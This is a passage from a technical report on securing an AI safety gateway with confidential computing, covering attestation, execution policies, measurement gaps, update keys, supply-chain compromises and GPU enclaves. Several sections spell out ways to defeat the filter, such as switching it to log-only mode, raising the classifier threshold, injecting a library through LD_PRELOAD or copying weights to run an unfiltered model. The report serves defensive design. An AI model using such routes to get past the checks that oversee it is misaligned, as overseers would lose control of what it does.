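The host handles both the policy and its hash, but the guest or the verifier can detect if it substitutes either. If the host supplies a different policy with a matching hash, the machine starts, but the quote contains a hash that the verifier does not expect. If it supplies the right hash with a different policy, the guest detects the mismatch. The verifier has to check both the launch measurement, which covers the kernel and agent, and the host data, which contains the policy hash. If it checks only the launch measurement, it will accept a genuine agent with any policy.

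The policy governs 17 kinds of command, including those that mount disks, create containers, run processes, send signals and read logs. A container image consists of stacked read-only layers, and the policy lists each layer's hash and the order of the layers. Order matters because an upper layer can hide files in a lower one. If an administrator edits the rules file inside the gateway's image, the hash of that layer no longer matches the policy and the agent does not mount it.

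### The inductive argument and its cost

Johnson and colleagues argue that a quote made at launch can cover everything the host does later. Their argument is a proof by induction, in which the container group's integrity and confidentiality are intact at the start and each step preserves them.

- **Start.** The hardware has measured the guest, including the agent, and the quote contains the hash of the execution policy. A verifier has accepted both, so the property holds.
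- **Step.** Suppose the property holds after n commands. If the policy refuses the next command, nothing changes. If the policy allows it, the agent carries it out as one indivisible action, and the policy's rules permit only actions that preserve the property. To get a harmful command through, an attacker would have to alter those rules, which would change the hash in the quote.
- **Result.** The property holds after any number of commands.

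The argument assumes that AMD's hardware and firmware work correctly, and it does not cover side channels. The list of governed commands must be complete, since one unlisted way for the host to affect the guest would invalidate the step. The paper describes the rules as carefully designed to preserve the property, but it supports this with a prose argument, not a machine-checked proof. The guest's kernel and agent must also be free of exploitable flaws.

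Even if all of this holds, the argument covers only commands from the host. A hostile prompt that exploits a bug in the gateway can change the gateway's behaviour without any such command. Johnson and colleagues also acknowledge that Parma does not protect against a compromised container that the customer has included in the policy, so attack B, in which the approved image contains an altered library, still works.

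The researchers measured the overhead on a server with a 32-core AMD processor. They compared ordinary containers with containers under SEV-SNP, and then added the execution policy.

| Workload | Slowdown from SEV-SNP | Further slowdown from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC2017, general computation | 13% on average | Under 1% |
| Redis, an in-memory database | 18% | About 1% |
| Nvidia Triton, serving machine-learning models | 26% | About 1% |

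Johnson and colleagues attribute most of the SEV-SNP slowdown to extra checks of who owns each memory page, which affect memory-intensive programs most. The policy itself adds little overhead, presumably because the agent evaluates it when the host manages containers and not when a user sends a request. A gateway that checks every prompt also adds processing time to each request.

### The Kata agent, initdata and a worked rule

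Confidential Containers, an open-source project, brings the same approach to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. Kubernetes groups containers into pods. The project builds on Kata Containers, which gives each pod its own small virtual machine. The Kata agent runs inside that virtual machine and takes commands from the host.

The project also had to allow legitimate changes that Kubernetes makes to a pod, such as adding environment variables. *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes* (Kulke, 2025) compares three ways to do this. Restricting Kubernetes to predictable operations is difficult because its interface is huge and still growing. Logging every command would require registers that some TEEs lack, and the verifier could not predict everything in the log. The project instead put a policy inside the TEE. This policy can require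 an exact image hash but allow certain added variables.

The policy reaches the guest in a file called initdata, which can also contain the address and certificate of the key broker. According to Red Hat, the host puts a hash of initdata in a field of the quote that is 32 bytes long on AMD SEV-SNP and 48 bytes long on Intel TDX. Edgeless Systems explains that a small program in a Contrast guest checks initdata against this field before the Kata agent starts.

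Kata policies use Rego, a language for writing rules. A simplified policy for the gateway might look like this, with an invented image hash and shorter field names than real policies use:

```
default CreateContainerRequest := false
default ExecProcessRequest := false
default SetPolicyRequest := false

CreateContainerRequest if {
    input.image == "a9c3"
    input.command == ["gateway", "--rules=/rules.json"]
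    input.env == ["MODE=enforce"]
}
```

Microsoft's *Security policy for Confidential Containers on Azure Kubernetes Service* describes how the agent consults the policy engine before it carries out a call. Suppose the host asks the agent to create a container from image a9c3, with the listed command and the setting MODE=enforce. The request meets all three conditions, so CreateContainerRequest becomes true and the agent starts the gateway.

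Now suppose an administrator sends the same request with MODE=log-only, which makes the gateway record forbidden requests but let them through. The last condition is false and no other rule applies, so the result stays at its default of false and the agent refuses the request. The agent also refuses any attempt to open a command line inside the container, because no rule can make ExecProcessRequest true.

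The administrator could instead edit the Rego file to allow these commands. *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), by kvant, a company that runs confidential containers on its own cluster, describes a hypothetical administrator who tries this. Editing the file changes the initdata's hash, so the key broker releases no secrets, and the workload starts "but stays locked".

The SetPolicyRequest line stops the host from replacing the policy after launch. Otherwise, the host could loosen the rules while the quote still contained the old hash, and the inductive argument would fail. The default settings may not prevent this. Red Hat's *Update kata-agent policy docs for CoCo* corrected the company's documentation to describe the default policy as permissive and set this command, among others, to false in the example. Red Hat also planned a restrictive default.

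Kulke notes that Kata policies also keep no memory of earlier commands, so they cannot easily require one container to start before another, although work on this was under way in 2025. Parma's policy can record what has already happened, for example to prevent the host from mounting a second disk over the first. Kata's command interface also keeps changing, sometimes to serve users who do not need confidentiality, and Kulke warns that a change could accidentally create a new way to attack the guest.

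### Measuring everything that can change a decision

A gateway can run exactly the approved code and still make the wrong decisions if someone changes its settings. Enforcement therefore requires complete measurement, meaning the quote must account for every input that can affect a decision.

Trail of Bits found two gaps of this kind in Meta's Private Processing service for WhatsApp before its launch. In one, the system loaded environment variables from files after the hardware had taken its measurement. An insider could have set LD_PRELOAD, a Linux variable that makes a program load an extra library when it starts, and the quote would have remained valid. In the gateway, such a library could make every check return "allowed". Meta now limits the characters that environment variables may contain and checks for dangerous variables.

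The other gap concerned ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware it has. A malicious hypervisor could have used them to describe fake devices with access to protected memory, and the guest would have granted that access when it started. Meta fixed this with a custom bootloader that checks the tables, so tampering now changes the measurement. The auditors recommend treating any data outside the measurement as hostile.

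The relevant inputs for the gateway include the rules file, the kernel's start-up options, the safety classifier's weights, and the score above which the classifier blocks a request. Raising that score from 0.5 to 0.99 could disable most of the filtering without changing any code. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) lists the language model, system prompts, and integrity-check thresholds among the items whose hashes Meta publishes in an outside log.

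Contrast's generated policies illustrate how easily an input can escape measurement. Edgeless Systems' *Policies* acknowledges three blind spots:

- The host can leave out an environment variable that was present when Contrast generated the policy. If the gateway enforces its rules only when it sees MODE=enforce, the host can disable them by omitting that setting. The simplified Rego rule above would catch this because it requires the exact list.
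- The host can leave out a whole container. If the classifier runs in its own container, the gateway has to refuse requests when the classifier does not answer.
- Contrast does not check the integrity of mounted volumes other than the container's root volume. Kubernetes users often supply configuration files through such volumes, so an operator could replace the gateway's rules if they arrive this way. Putting the rules inside the container image avoids the problem.

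The policy has to come from a trustworthy source. Edgeless Systems warns that anyone who can tamper with the computer that generates the policy might compromise the whole deployment. The hash would then match the policy even though the policy was bad.

### Making the gateway the only way through

Even a completely measured gateway cannot control requests that never reach it. Every governed action must pass through the check, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. Sending requests to the gateway by default is not enough, because the operator controls the network and can bypass it. A stronger method is to make the action impossible without a credential or signing key that only the policy engine holds.

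For example, the model server could accept connections only from a program that holds a particular private key. The gateway would receive this key through key release, so an altered gateway could not reach the model.

In Contrast, pods use certificates to recognise each other. Edgeless Systems' *The Contrast Coordinator* describes a central service, itself running in a confidential container, that checks each pod's quote and gives certificates only to pods on an approved list, called the manifest. A policy engine could also hold an AI agent's access token for an outside service.

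This works only if no other copy of the key exists. If an engineer creates the key on a laptop and uploads it to a broker, someone may be able to recover it from the laptop. Creating the key inside the enclave is safer, but a key that exists only in memory disappears when the machine restarts. Contrast's coordinator derives its signing key from a secret seed, and a designated person can decrypt a copy of the seed to recover the coordinator after a restart. That person therefore has another way to access whatever the seed protects. If several coordinators are running, a restarted one can recover from the others, but the designated person can still decrypt the seed.

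If the model server runs on an ordinary machine, its administrator can remove the check for the gateway's certificate. The server must therefore also run in a TEE, or belong to someone the operator does not control. None of this prevents attack C if the operator already has readable weights.

User connections must also end inside the TEE. kvant warns that a proxy that decrypts traffic outside the TEE exposes the data to anyone with access to that machine. Such a proxy could also forward the decrypted requests to a different model.

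### Changing the rules without letting the host change them

Companies have legitimate reasons to change a gateway, such as new rules or security fixes. In Parma, a new container image requires a new execution policy, which has a new hash, so every key broker that expects the old hash needs an update. Johnson and colleagues consider this strictness desirable in many cases but recognise that some users will want more flexibility.

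Contrast lets an authorised person replace the manifest while the coordinator is running, which makes updates easier. According to Edgeless Systems, the manifest contains the accepted initdata hashes and reference values such as minimum firmware versions. Edgeless Systems' *Manifest update* explains that changing it requires the workload owner's private key, which can stay in a hardware security module, a separate device that signs data without exposing the key. After an update, the coordinator issues certificates from a new authority, and the administrator must restart the pods so that they get them. Services with the new certificates reject older ones, so a pod with a known vulnerability cannot keep communicating with the patched parts of the system.

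A gateway meant to bind an AI company should not depend on a key that the company alone controls. Contrast's manifest can list several owner keys, but according to the documentation, an update requires only access to "a trusted workload owner key", so each extra key seems to add another person who can change the manifest alone. The update program inside the enclave could instead require signatures from, say, two of three parties: the company, an auditor and an independent trustee. The parties could also use threshold cryptography, in which each holds part of a key and they jointly produce one signature. Either way, neither the company nor the auditor could loosen the rules alone.

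Updates also make rollback attacks possible, in which an attacker restores an old version that the owner once approved. Suppose the company approved permissive rules in March and stricter ones in April. An attacker who saved the signed March update might submit it again in May. With Contrast's externally signed updates, the signature covers the new manifest and a hash representing the latest state of the manifest history. The March signature covers an earlier state of that history, so the coordinator should reject it in May.

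Stored data needs its own protection against rollback. Contrast keeps its manifest history on the untrusted cluster, with a signature on the latest entry and hashes linking it to earlier ones. This reveals altered entries, but an old entry still has a valid signature. Edgeless Systems' description does not make clear what would stop a host from restoring a complete older history and restarting every coordinator. A client that remembers the last history it saw could detect this. Parma has a similar limitation with writable disks, because its integrity checks do not detect when someone restores an old block of data. A hash tree over the whole disk would detect this, but Johnson and colleagues warn that updating it would be very slow.

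Meta uses expiry dates and a revocation list to block old releases. Approval of the base virtual machine image expires after weeks, and approval of a model expires after months. Meta publishes a new revocation list every three hours, and the signature on each list is valid for 24 hours. A host that withholds new lists could therefore keep a revoked release in use for about a day at most.

These limits require a reliable clock. Meta combines a processor counter that the hypervisor cannot influence with an authenticated time from the network. When one Meta enclave checks another, it uses the later of its own time and the time in the client's request. It also applies the higher of the two sides' minimum firmware versions, so an outdated setting on either side cannot weaken the check.

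Waiting for several reviewers to approve an emergency fix leaves a known vulnerability open. When an outside vendor has shared a fix with Meta in confidence, Meta may delay giving researchers the affected software, typically for up to 90 days. During that time, phones can accept a release that outside researchers have not been able to inspect.

The gateway could handle emergencies by letting one authorised person revoke a release or shut down the service, while requiring joint approval for any change that might permit more requests. Adding an entry to a revocation list can only withdraw permission, so it is relatively safe to do quickly. A code update is harder to classify because a program cannot generally determine whether new code is stricter than the old code.

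### Who controls the update key

A critic could object that this design only moves the administrator's power to whoever signs updates. If an AI company holds the update key, it can approve a permissive policy, and the hardware will enforce it.

Contrast can remove that power altogether. Edgeless Systems' *Immutable deployments with Contrast* explains how to start a deployment without an owner key, after which nobody can update the manifest in the normal way. Whoever holds the recovery key can still force a change if they have access to the stored manifests. Removing that key as well prevents this, but the coordinator can then never recover after a restart, and any encrypted data tied to it is lost. Anyone checking the deployment can confirm from its history that no manifest ever contained either kind of key. Such a deployment could suit a short audit or a one-off computation between parties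 who distrust each other. It suits a public AI gateway less well, because the company could not fix a vulnerability without building a new deployment and persuading every user to trust it.

Protecting the verifier is not sufficient either. kvant runs its key broker on a separate IBM confidential computing platform and describes the resulting chain of trust as "something close to unbreakable". The separate platform may keep cluster administrators away from the broker, but whoever writes the broker's policy can still influence what it does.

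The objection is partly right for a gateway that has to change. A company with sole control of the update key can still change the rules, but an administrator without the key no longer can, and the company's change produces a new hash. The new hash helps users and auditors only if their own software does not automatically accept every hash the company approves. Meta, for example, operates the WhatsApp service and also writes the app that checks it. The app requires a signature from Cloudflare, an outside company, showing that it has logged the hash of each release, which makes a secret change harder. Meta does not describe any role for Cloudflare in approving what a release does.

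## Compromised dependencies and the link from source code to running code

Logging every release with an outside company makes secret changes visible, but it does not help if an AI company unknowingly builds a bad release. The gateway's image contains the gateway program, the libraries it imports directly or indirectly, and an operating system. In attack B, someone alters one of these so that every request counts as safe. Whether attestation catches this depends on when the alteration happens.

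| When the dependency changes | Effect on the quote | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| After the developer publishes the expected measurement | The measurement stops matching | Attestation itself |
| Before the developer builds the image | The measurement matches, because the expected value already includes the altered library | Pinned dependencies, reproducible builds, signed provenance, transparency logs |
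| After the machine launches | The launch measurement stays the same | Read-only disks, execution policies, run-time measurement |

Key release already handles a swap after publication, because the broker does not send a log-signing key to an altered gateway. The other two cases need further defences.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source AI gateway that passes requests from applications to many language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to an outside server. The company does not report any change to the gateway's decisions, but the malicious code was part of the gateway itself and could presumably have disabled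 a filter just as easily.

LiteLLM's source code was clean throughout. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's build system. The build system did not pin the scanner to a specific version, and all its steps shared one environment that held long-lived publishing credentials. A compromised copy of the scanner could therefore read those credentials, and the attackers apparently used them to upload packages directly.

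LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time seems more plausible, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, and LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute.

If an AI company had built its gateway image with the newest LiteLLM during those hours, it would have measured the malicious image and published the hash, and the gateway would have passed attestation.

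### Pinning dependencies by hash

A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package a program needs, including indirect dependencies. The installer rejects any file whose hash differs. PyPI warns that a list of names and versions, such as the output of Python's "pip freeze" command, is not a lock file, because an installer using it would not detect a different file under the same version number.

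Pinning would have kept the malicious LiteLLM packages out of any build whose lock file predated them. LiteLLM says its official container image was unaffected because its dependencies were pinned. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned, so they fetched the latest version. Some users could also have received LiteLLM only as a dependency of an agent framework.

A developer who refreshed the lock file during the attack would have pinned the malicious version. PyPI therefore also recommends a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore releases less than, say, three days old. PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM versions well within three days, so a cooldown of that length would have blocked them. Cooldowns don't help against a backdoor that stays hidden for longer, and they can delay urgent security fixes. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, bypass the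 cooldown by default for security updates.

The same precautions apply to tools that run during a build but never become part of the product. Pinning the scanner would have made LiteLLM's own build safer, provided the pinned copy was clean.

### Reproducible builds

Even with every dependency pinned, an auditor who has read the gateway's source code still needs to know that the running binary was built from that code. A reproducible build gives anyone the same binary, bit for bit, from the same source. If the whole image is reproducible, the auditor can rebuild it and calculate the expected measurement without relying on the company's published value.

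Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Attestable Builds* why builds are difficult to reproduce. Timestamps, file order, directory names and uninitialised memory can change the output. Some images contain signed components, and common signature schemes need random numbers that cannot safely be made predictable. Every dependency has to be reproducible too. Debian, a large Linux distribution, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. Its share of unreproducible packages fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release.

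Rebuilding exposes tampering that happens between the source code and the binary. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders on the company's build server added code to its software updates but left the source repository unchanged, so an independent rebuild would have produced a different file. The malicious LiteLLM packages would also have failed a comparison with the source code. LiteLLM made this comparison for earlier releases after the attack, but it can stop an installation only if someone makes it before installing. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that reproducible builds improve security only if independent parties keep rebuilding and comparing.

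If an AI company keeps its gateway's code secret, the public cannot rebuild it, although the company could give an auditor access. And if the source code contains a backdoor, everyone who rebuilds it will get the same backdoored binary.

### Signed provenance and the SLSA levels

Provenance is a record of which source code and build process produced a file. A user can check signed provenance in seconds, without repeating the build. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry framework, grades it in levels:

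- Level 1 requires a record of how the package was built, which helps to catch mistakes.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to sign the record, which exposes tampering after the build.
- Level 3 requires a hardened build platform, to prevent tampering during the build.

The malicious LiteLLM packages bypassed the official build process, so a user who required provenance, a signed statement that a package came from that process, would have rejected them. However, LiteLLM adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers only after the attack. This feature supports such statements and replaces long-lived upload credentials with short-lived ones tied to a build platform. Users in March therefore probably had no official provenance to check.

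Attackers can also take over the official build process. On 11 May 2026, attackers compromised 84 files across 42 packages from TanStack, a web software project, by misusing its legitimate build pipeline. The worm they released spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the AI company Mistral AI. SLSA (2026) acknowledges that the provenance on these packages was cryptographically valid and indistinguishable from genuine provenance.

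The security firm StepSecurity said the packages carried valid Level 3 provenance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, but the SLSA project says the build platform did not meet Level 3's isolation requirements. The signature was genuine, but it could not prove that the platform met Level 3. A verifier has to decide separately which build platforms to trust, much as it decides which measurements to accept.

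### Transparency logs

A company could also build a special gateway for one customer, with valid provenance, and keep it secret from everyone else. A transparency log is a public, append-only record of releases that makes this harder. Most logs store the hashes of releases in a Merkle tree, which combines them in pairs until one value, the root, represents the whole log. For four releases with hashes a, b, c and d, the root is:

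root = Hash(Hash(a, b), Hash(c, d))

To prove that release c is in the log, the operator supplies d and Hash(a, b). The user already has c, so they can calculate the root and check that it matches the published one. The proof stays short as the log grows, and a log of a million releases needs only about 20 hashes. A second kind of proof shows that the log behind a newer root only adds entries to the log behind an older one, without changing or removing earlier entries.

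The operator could still show different logs to different users. Independent witnesses prevent this by comparing and signing the roots they see, provided enough of them are honest.

If LiteLLM's users had accepted only logged releases, the attackers would have had to log their packages publicly, and an automatic monitor could have alerted the maintainers to a release they had not made. In the actual attack, the first report reached PyPI 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. Logging a release does not involve checking what its code does, so a compromised release gets an ordinary entry. After someone discovers the problem, the log helps to identify affected releases, and it can carry revocation notices that users check before running anything.

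### Building the software inside a TEE

Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the build in a TEE, so that the hardware signs a statement linking the binary to its source code. Nobody has to repeat the build to check that link, and the source can remain private. Their prototype uses AWS Nitro Enclaves.

1. The build service starts a fresh enclave from a public image with known measurements.
2. A small program in the enclave, the Enclave Client, starts a sandbox.
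3. The sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions and reports their hash to the Enclave Client, which accepts this hash only once.
4. The build runs in the sandbox, which the Enclave Client treats as untrusted from this point on.
5. The sandbox reports the hash of the finished file.
6. The hardware signs a document containing the enclave's measurements, the source hash and the file hash. The build service publishes this document in a transparency log.

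The sandbox is necessary because build scripts can run arbitrary code. Without the sandbox, a malicious script could change the recorded source hash after the build started, and the hardware would sign the false value. Current hardware does not allow one enclave inside another, so the prototype isolates the build scripts with software. The hash of the finished file needs less protection, because users compare it with the file they downloaded.

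The researchers built eleven projects, including the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible. The projects needed no source code changes, and switching an existing build to the system typically takes fewer than ten lines of configuration. The table shows average times over three runs.

| Build | Ordinary server | Enclave, standard sandbox | Enclave, hardened sandbox |
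|---|---|---|---|
| NeoVim, a text editor | 185 seconds | 167 seconds | 312 seconds |
| Clang | 54 minutes | 63 minutes | 79 minutes |
| All eleven projects | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 14 min |

The total time rose by 14% with the standard sandbox and 62% with the hardened one, which intercepts every request the build makes to the operating system. Starting an enclave added about 42 seconds, though a service could start some in advance. NeoVim built faster in the standard enclave, probably because the enclave keeps its files in memory.

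Users of this system must trust the hardware vendor, the Enclave Client, the sandbox and the compiler inside the enclave image. Hugenroth and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, an automated verification tool, but the proof assumes that the TEE itself is trustworthy. A compromised compiler could insert a backdoor into every program it builds, so they recommend making the first enclave image reproducible. They also suggest running one reproducible build in enclaves from several vendors. If the outputs match, only one of those vendors has to be honest, and the user doesn't need to know which.

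An attestable build would not have protected a company that had not pinned its version of LiteLLM. The paper's design lets builds download dependencies from the internet and relies on lock files to fix their contents. If the gateway's build instructions requested the newest LiteLLM, the source hash would have been the same before and during the attack, and the hardware would have signed an accurate statement about a malicious binary. The design also includes an optional log of the build's network traffic, which could help investigators afterwards.

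Attestable builds also don't remove a backdoor that is in the source code. In the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool, the attacker hid a malicious file in the release archive but not in the public repository. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that attestable builds would have forced the attacker to put this file in the repository, where reviewers could find it, though someone would still have had to notice it.

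### Code that arrives after launch

All of these methods apply only to the image the machine started with. A service can load more code later, such as when the gateway installs a plugin or Kubernetes adds a helper container to a pod. Galanou and colleagues note that workload owners may not know about such added containers. Tools that configure a virtual machine after it boots can also change its software and security settings without changing the launch measurement.

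The simplest defence, where possible, is to allow no new code. The gateway's files can be stored on a read-only disk protected by a tree of hashes, whose top hash is included in the measured boot settings. The kernel then rejects any block that does not match its hash. In Galanou and colleagues' AMD SEV-SNP prototype, checking a 2.6-gigabyte disk added about 2.6 seconds to start-up. Parma's execution policy likewise stops the host from starting unlisted containers.

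A service that must load new code can record it in run-time measurement registers. As with the registers that record the boot sequence, software can add a measurement but cannot erase one. Intel TDX provides four run-time registers, and their values appear in the quote. As with reloaded rules, the gateway has to extend a register with a plugin's hash before running the plugin. A malicious plugin then cannot remove the record that it was loaded. It may still be able to interfere with the software that makes later measurements, so a verifier cannot rely on entries made after the plugin's own.

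The verifier also has to request a new quote after the plugin arrives, and it needs an expected hash for every file the service might load. Those hashes are difficult to keep current for software that changes often.

AMD SEV-SNP has no equivalent registers, and a virtual TPM used in their place is only as reliable as its supplier. Newer designs move the TPM inside the protected guest, but Galanou and colleagues note that this requires substantial changes to the guest's software.

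On Linux, the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can measure programs, libraries and configuration files by logging their hashes as software opens them or maps them into memory. Because IMA records files, an attacker who exploits a bug to change a running program directly in memory may leave no entry in the log.

IMA also keeps one log for the whole machine, which is awkward if several customers share it. Galanou and colleagues therefore designed a system that gives each verifier evidence about only the relevant workload. It has three main parts:

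- The policy enforcer applies authorised settings and controls access to protected files. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small checked programs inside the kernel.
- The recorder logs file hashes, configuration changes and other selected events. Other programs cannot write to its log.
- The reporter creates a key pair at start-up and places the public key in the AMD quote. It later uses the private key to sign the evidence a verifier requests, together with the verifier's nonce.

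They tested the recording part on software builds, running between 1 and 64 at once.

| Recording method | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| IMA, building OpenSSL | 3.4% slower with 8 builds at once, 58% with 64 |
| IMA, building the Linux kernel | About 5% slower with one build, 62% with 64 |
| eBPF program that records source downloads | Negligible at every scale |

eBPF does better in the comparison partly because its program does much less. It watches for commands from Git, the common version-control tool, and records the repository and version, whereas IMA hashes files across the whole system. The eBPF program would presumably miss code that a build script downloaded by another method. Producing a signed report on one workload took about 12 milliseconds, so a verifier could request one frequently. The researchers have not yet tested databases, machine-learning services or long-running workloads.

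The design depends on the guest's kernel being trustworthy, and it does not cover side channels or attacks that restore old data. Galanou and colleagues criticise Parma's policy as static and confined to startup, but the policy also applies to every later command from the host. Parma blocks unapproved commands before they run, whereas much of the newer system's value comes from recording what happened inside the guest.

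Run-time measurement would have partly protected a gateway that installed LiteLLM each time it started. The log would have contained unfamiliar hashes, and a broker that checked them could have withheld its keys. But PyPI says the malware ran on installation, so it could have stolen any secrets already on the machine before the broker received a quote.

### Keeping a bad library away from the policy engine

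Since some compromised dependencies will get through, the gateway should limit what they can reach. A smaller image helps because it gives attackers fewer packages to compromise. A program that applies a policy file and runs a classifier needs far fewer libraries than code that connects to many model providers.

The company could therefore put the policy engine in one enclave and the code that handles connections in another. A malicious library in the connection code could not change the rules in memory or read the log-signing key. Limiting network access also helps. The LiteLLM malware sent stolen secrets to an outside server, and an enclave that could connect only to the model and the log would have prevented that connection.

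Separation works only if the connection code cannot misrepresent requests. If it sends a harmless prompt to the policy engine and a different one to the model, the policy check is useless. The policy engine should forward the approved text directly to the model, or sign a hash of that text for the model server to verify. It must also treat everything it receives from the other enclave as potentially hostile.

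The same principle applies to the build system. Dholakia and Jaff plan to run LiteLLM's tests, security scans and publishing steps in separate environments, so a compromised scanner would have no publishing credentials to steal.

Separation offers less protection if the checking software is the compromised dependency. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026), an attacker published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, a Python framework for checking the inputs and outputs of language models, on 11 May 2026. Researchers identified the package within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined it. *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), a record in the open vulnerability database OSV, attributes the malicious version to the worm that spread through TanStack's packages and describes it as stealing credentials.

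A library with that role could also approve every request. Running it in a separate enclave would protect it from the rest of the service but would not make its answers correct. The company could guard against this by running a second check in its own enclave, built on different libraries, and refusing any request that either check rejects.

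## Protecting model-serving code and weights on GPUs

The gateway can run on an ordinary processor, but large models run on graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU is a separate device with its own memory, and on a normal server the host controls it. If only the gateway ran in a TEE, the operator could read prompts on their way to the GPU, copy the model's weights, or tamper with answers before the gateway received them. The protected boundary therefore has to include the GPU.

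### From prompt to answer

Meta's Private Processing, which produces AI summaries of WhatsApp messages, is an example of how these parts work together. As with the services from Apple, Google and Tinfoil that Gloria Z cites, the user's device checks the server's quote before sending any data. Meta's white paper describes the route the data takes. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), the full report of the Trail of Bits audit, adds details of the separate enclaves.

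1. The phone connects through a relay run by Fastly, an outside company, which hides the phone's internet address. Meta's load balancer then picks an enclave without knowing who the user is.
2. This enclave, the orchestrator, returns a fresh quote. The phone checks the quote and Cloudflare's signatures on the logged software. If a check fails, it closes the connection without sending the messages.
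3. The phone encrypts its request to the orchestrator.
4. The orchestrator checks the quote of a second enclave, the predictor, and sends it the request over another encrypted connection.
5. The predictor's CPU encrypts the data for an NVIDIA H100 GPU, which decrypts it and runs the language model.
6. The orchestrator sends the model's answer to a third enclave, the output guard, where another model on another H100 checks it.
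7. The orchestrator encrypts the result and returns it to the phone.

The phone directly verifies only the orchestrator. It relies on the orchestrator's code to reject a predictor or output guard that runs unapproved software, so someone has to review that code. Meta told the auditors that it was exploring ways to send the other enclaves' measurements to the phone.

Even with encryption, the host could infer a filter's decision from the amount of traffic if the classifier sent a long reply for harmless text and a short one for flagged text. Meta says it designed the system to conceal the size of this traffic.

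### How a GPU joins the boundary

NVIDIA gives each confidential GPU a private signing key at manufacture and says that it never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host. The key plays the same part as the chip key behind an AMD quote. In Meta's system, the confidential virtual machine uses it to check the GPU at boot:

1. The GPU verifies NVIDIA's signature on its firmware before running it, and measures the firmware and its own state.
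2. The virtual machine asks the GPU for a signed report of these measurements.
3. The virtual machine compares the report with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. For some of the firmware, it accepts only the versions that Meta has installed in its data centres.
4. If everything matches, the driver opens an encrypted session with the GPU. Otherwise the virtual machine shuts down.

In this procedure, the virtual machine checks the GPU but not vice versa, so an outside verifier needs evidence about both. NVIDIA's attestation service accepts the GPU's report together with the AMD or Intel measurements. The company describes this as a one-time step at start-up that adds no delay to individual requests.

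Data then crosses PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU, as ciphertext. The driver places each encrypted transfer in a staging buffer in ordinary memory, where the host can see the data but not decrypt it. The GPU also locks debugging interfaces and performance counters that could leak what it is computing.

Software can fail to use these protections. Trail of Bits found before launch that Meta's model servers did not verify the GPU's attestation. A malicious host could presumably have attached a GPU with confidential mode switched off. Meta has fixed this, but an attacker who can forge a GPU's attestation would still pass the check.

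### What Hopper and Blackwell leave exposed

NVIDIA introduced confidential mode in its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and extended it in its Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200 and B300. The two generations differ most in how they protect NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs that run one large model together.

| Part of the system | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
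| GPU to GPU over NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted for up to eight GPUs |
| GPU memory | Not encrypted, according to Meta | Reportedly encrypted, but without an independent test |
| Debugging and profiling | Locked | Locked |

Meta acknowledges that someone might intercept data from Hopper's memory or NVLink. It considers the memory hard to tap because of the chip's packaging and the memory's high bandwidth. For NVLink, it relies partly on the connection's speed and the current lack of commercial equipment for reading it. These practical obstacles could disappear if somebody built the equipment.

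*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes weights and user data on Blackwell as encrypted both in GPU memory and on the links. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and took the security guarantees as given. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes both Hopper and Blackwell as "memory-encrypted", which conflicts with Meta's more specific account of Hopper.

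These gaps matter for policy enforcement because an operator who read the weights off an exposed link could run an unfiltered copy of the model (attack C) without touching the gateway.

Confidential-computing hardware is less helpful for larger services, which spread their work over several machines. Ordinary AI clusters let network cards write directly into GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so data must travel from the GPU to a CPU, over the network to another CPU, and then to the second GPU. A new standard called TDISP would let a confidential virtual machine securely attach a GPU or network card and restore the direct route, but the hardware and drivers they tested did not yet support it.

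### Accelerators without a confidential mode

Many AI chips have no confidential mode. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, compares chips that have a confidential mode with chips that lack one and are controlled by a CPU enclave.

A chip with native support for confidential computing isolates its own memory, decrypts incoming data and attests to its own state. In one version of this design, only the accelerator holds the decryption key, and the CPU passes along data it cannot read. In another, the CPU has its own enclave, which decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the accelerator. Meta's service works this way. The first version would require the safety classifier to run on the accelerator, because a gateway on the CPU cannot screen a prompt it cannot decrypt.

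If the accelerator is an ordinary chip, the enclave can instead have sole access to it. The CPU or hypervisor might allow only the enclave's processor cores to reach the accelerator, or the whole virtual machine can count as the enclave, with the accelerator attached to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight", because data travels from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted and some side channels remain. It also needs other protections, such as isolation inside the accelerator and disabled debugging.

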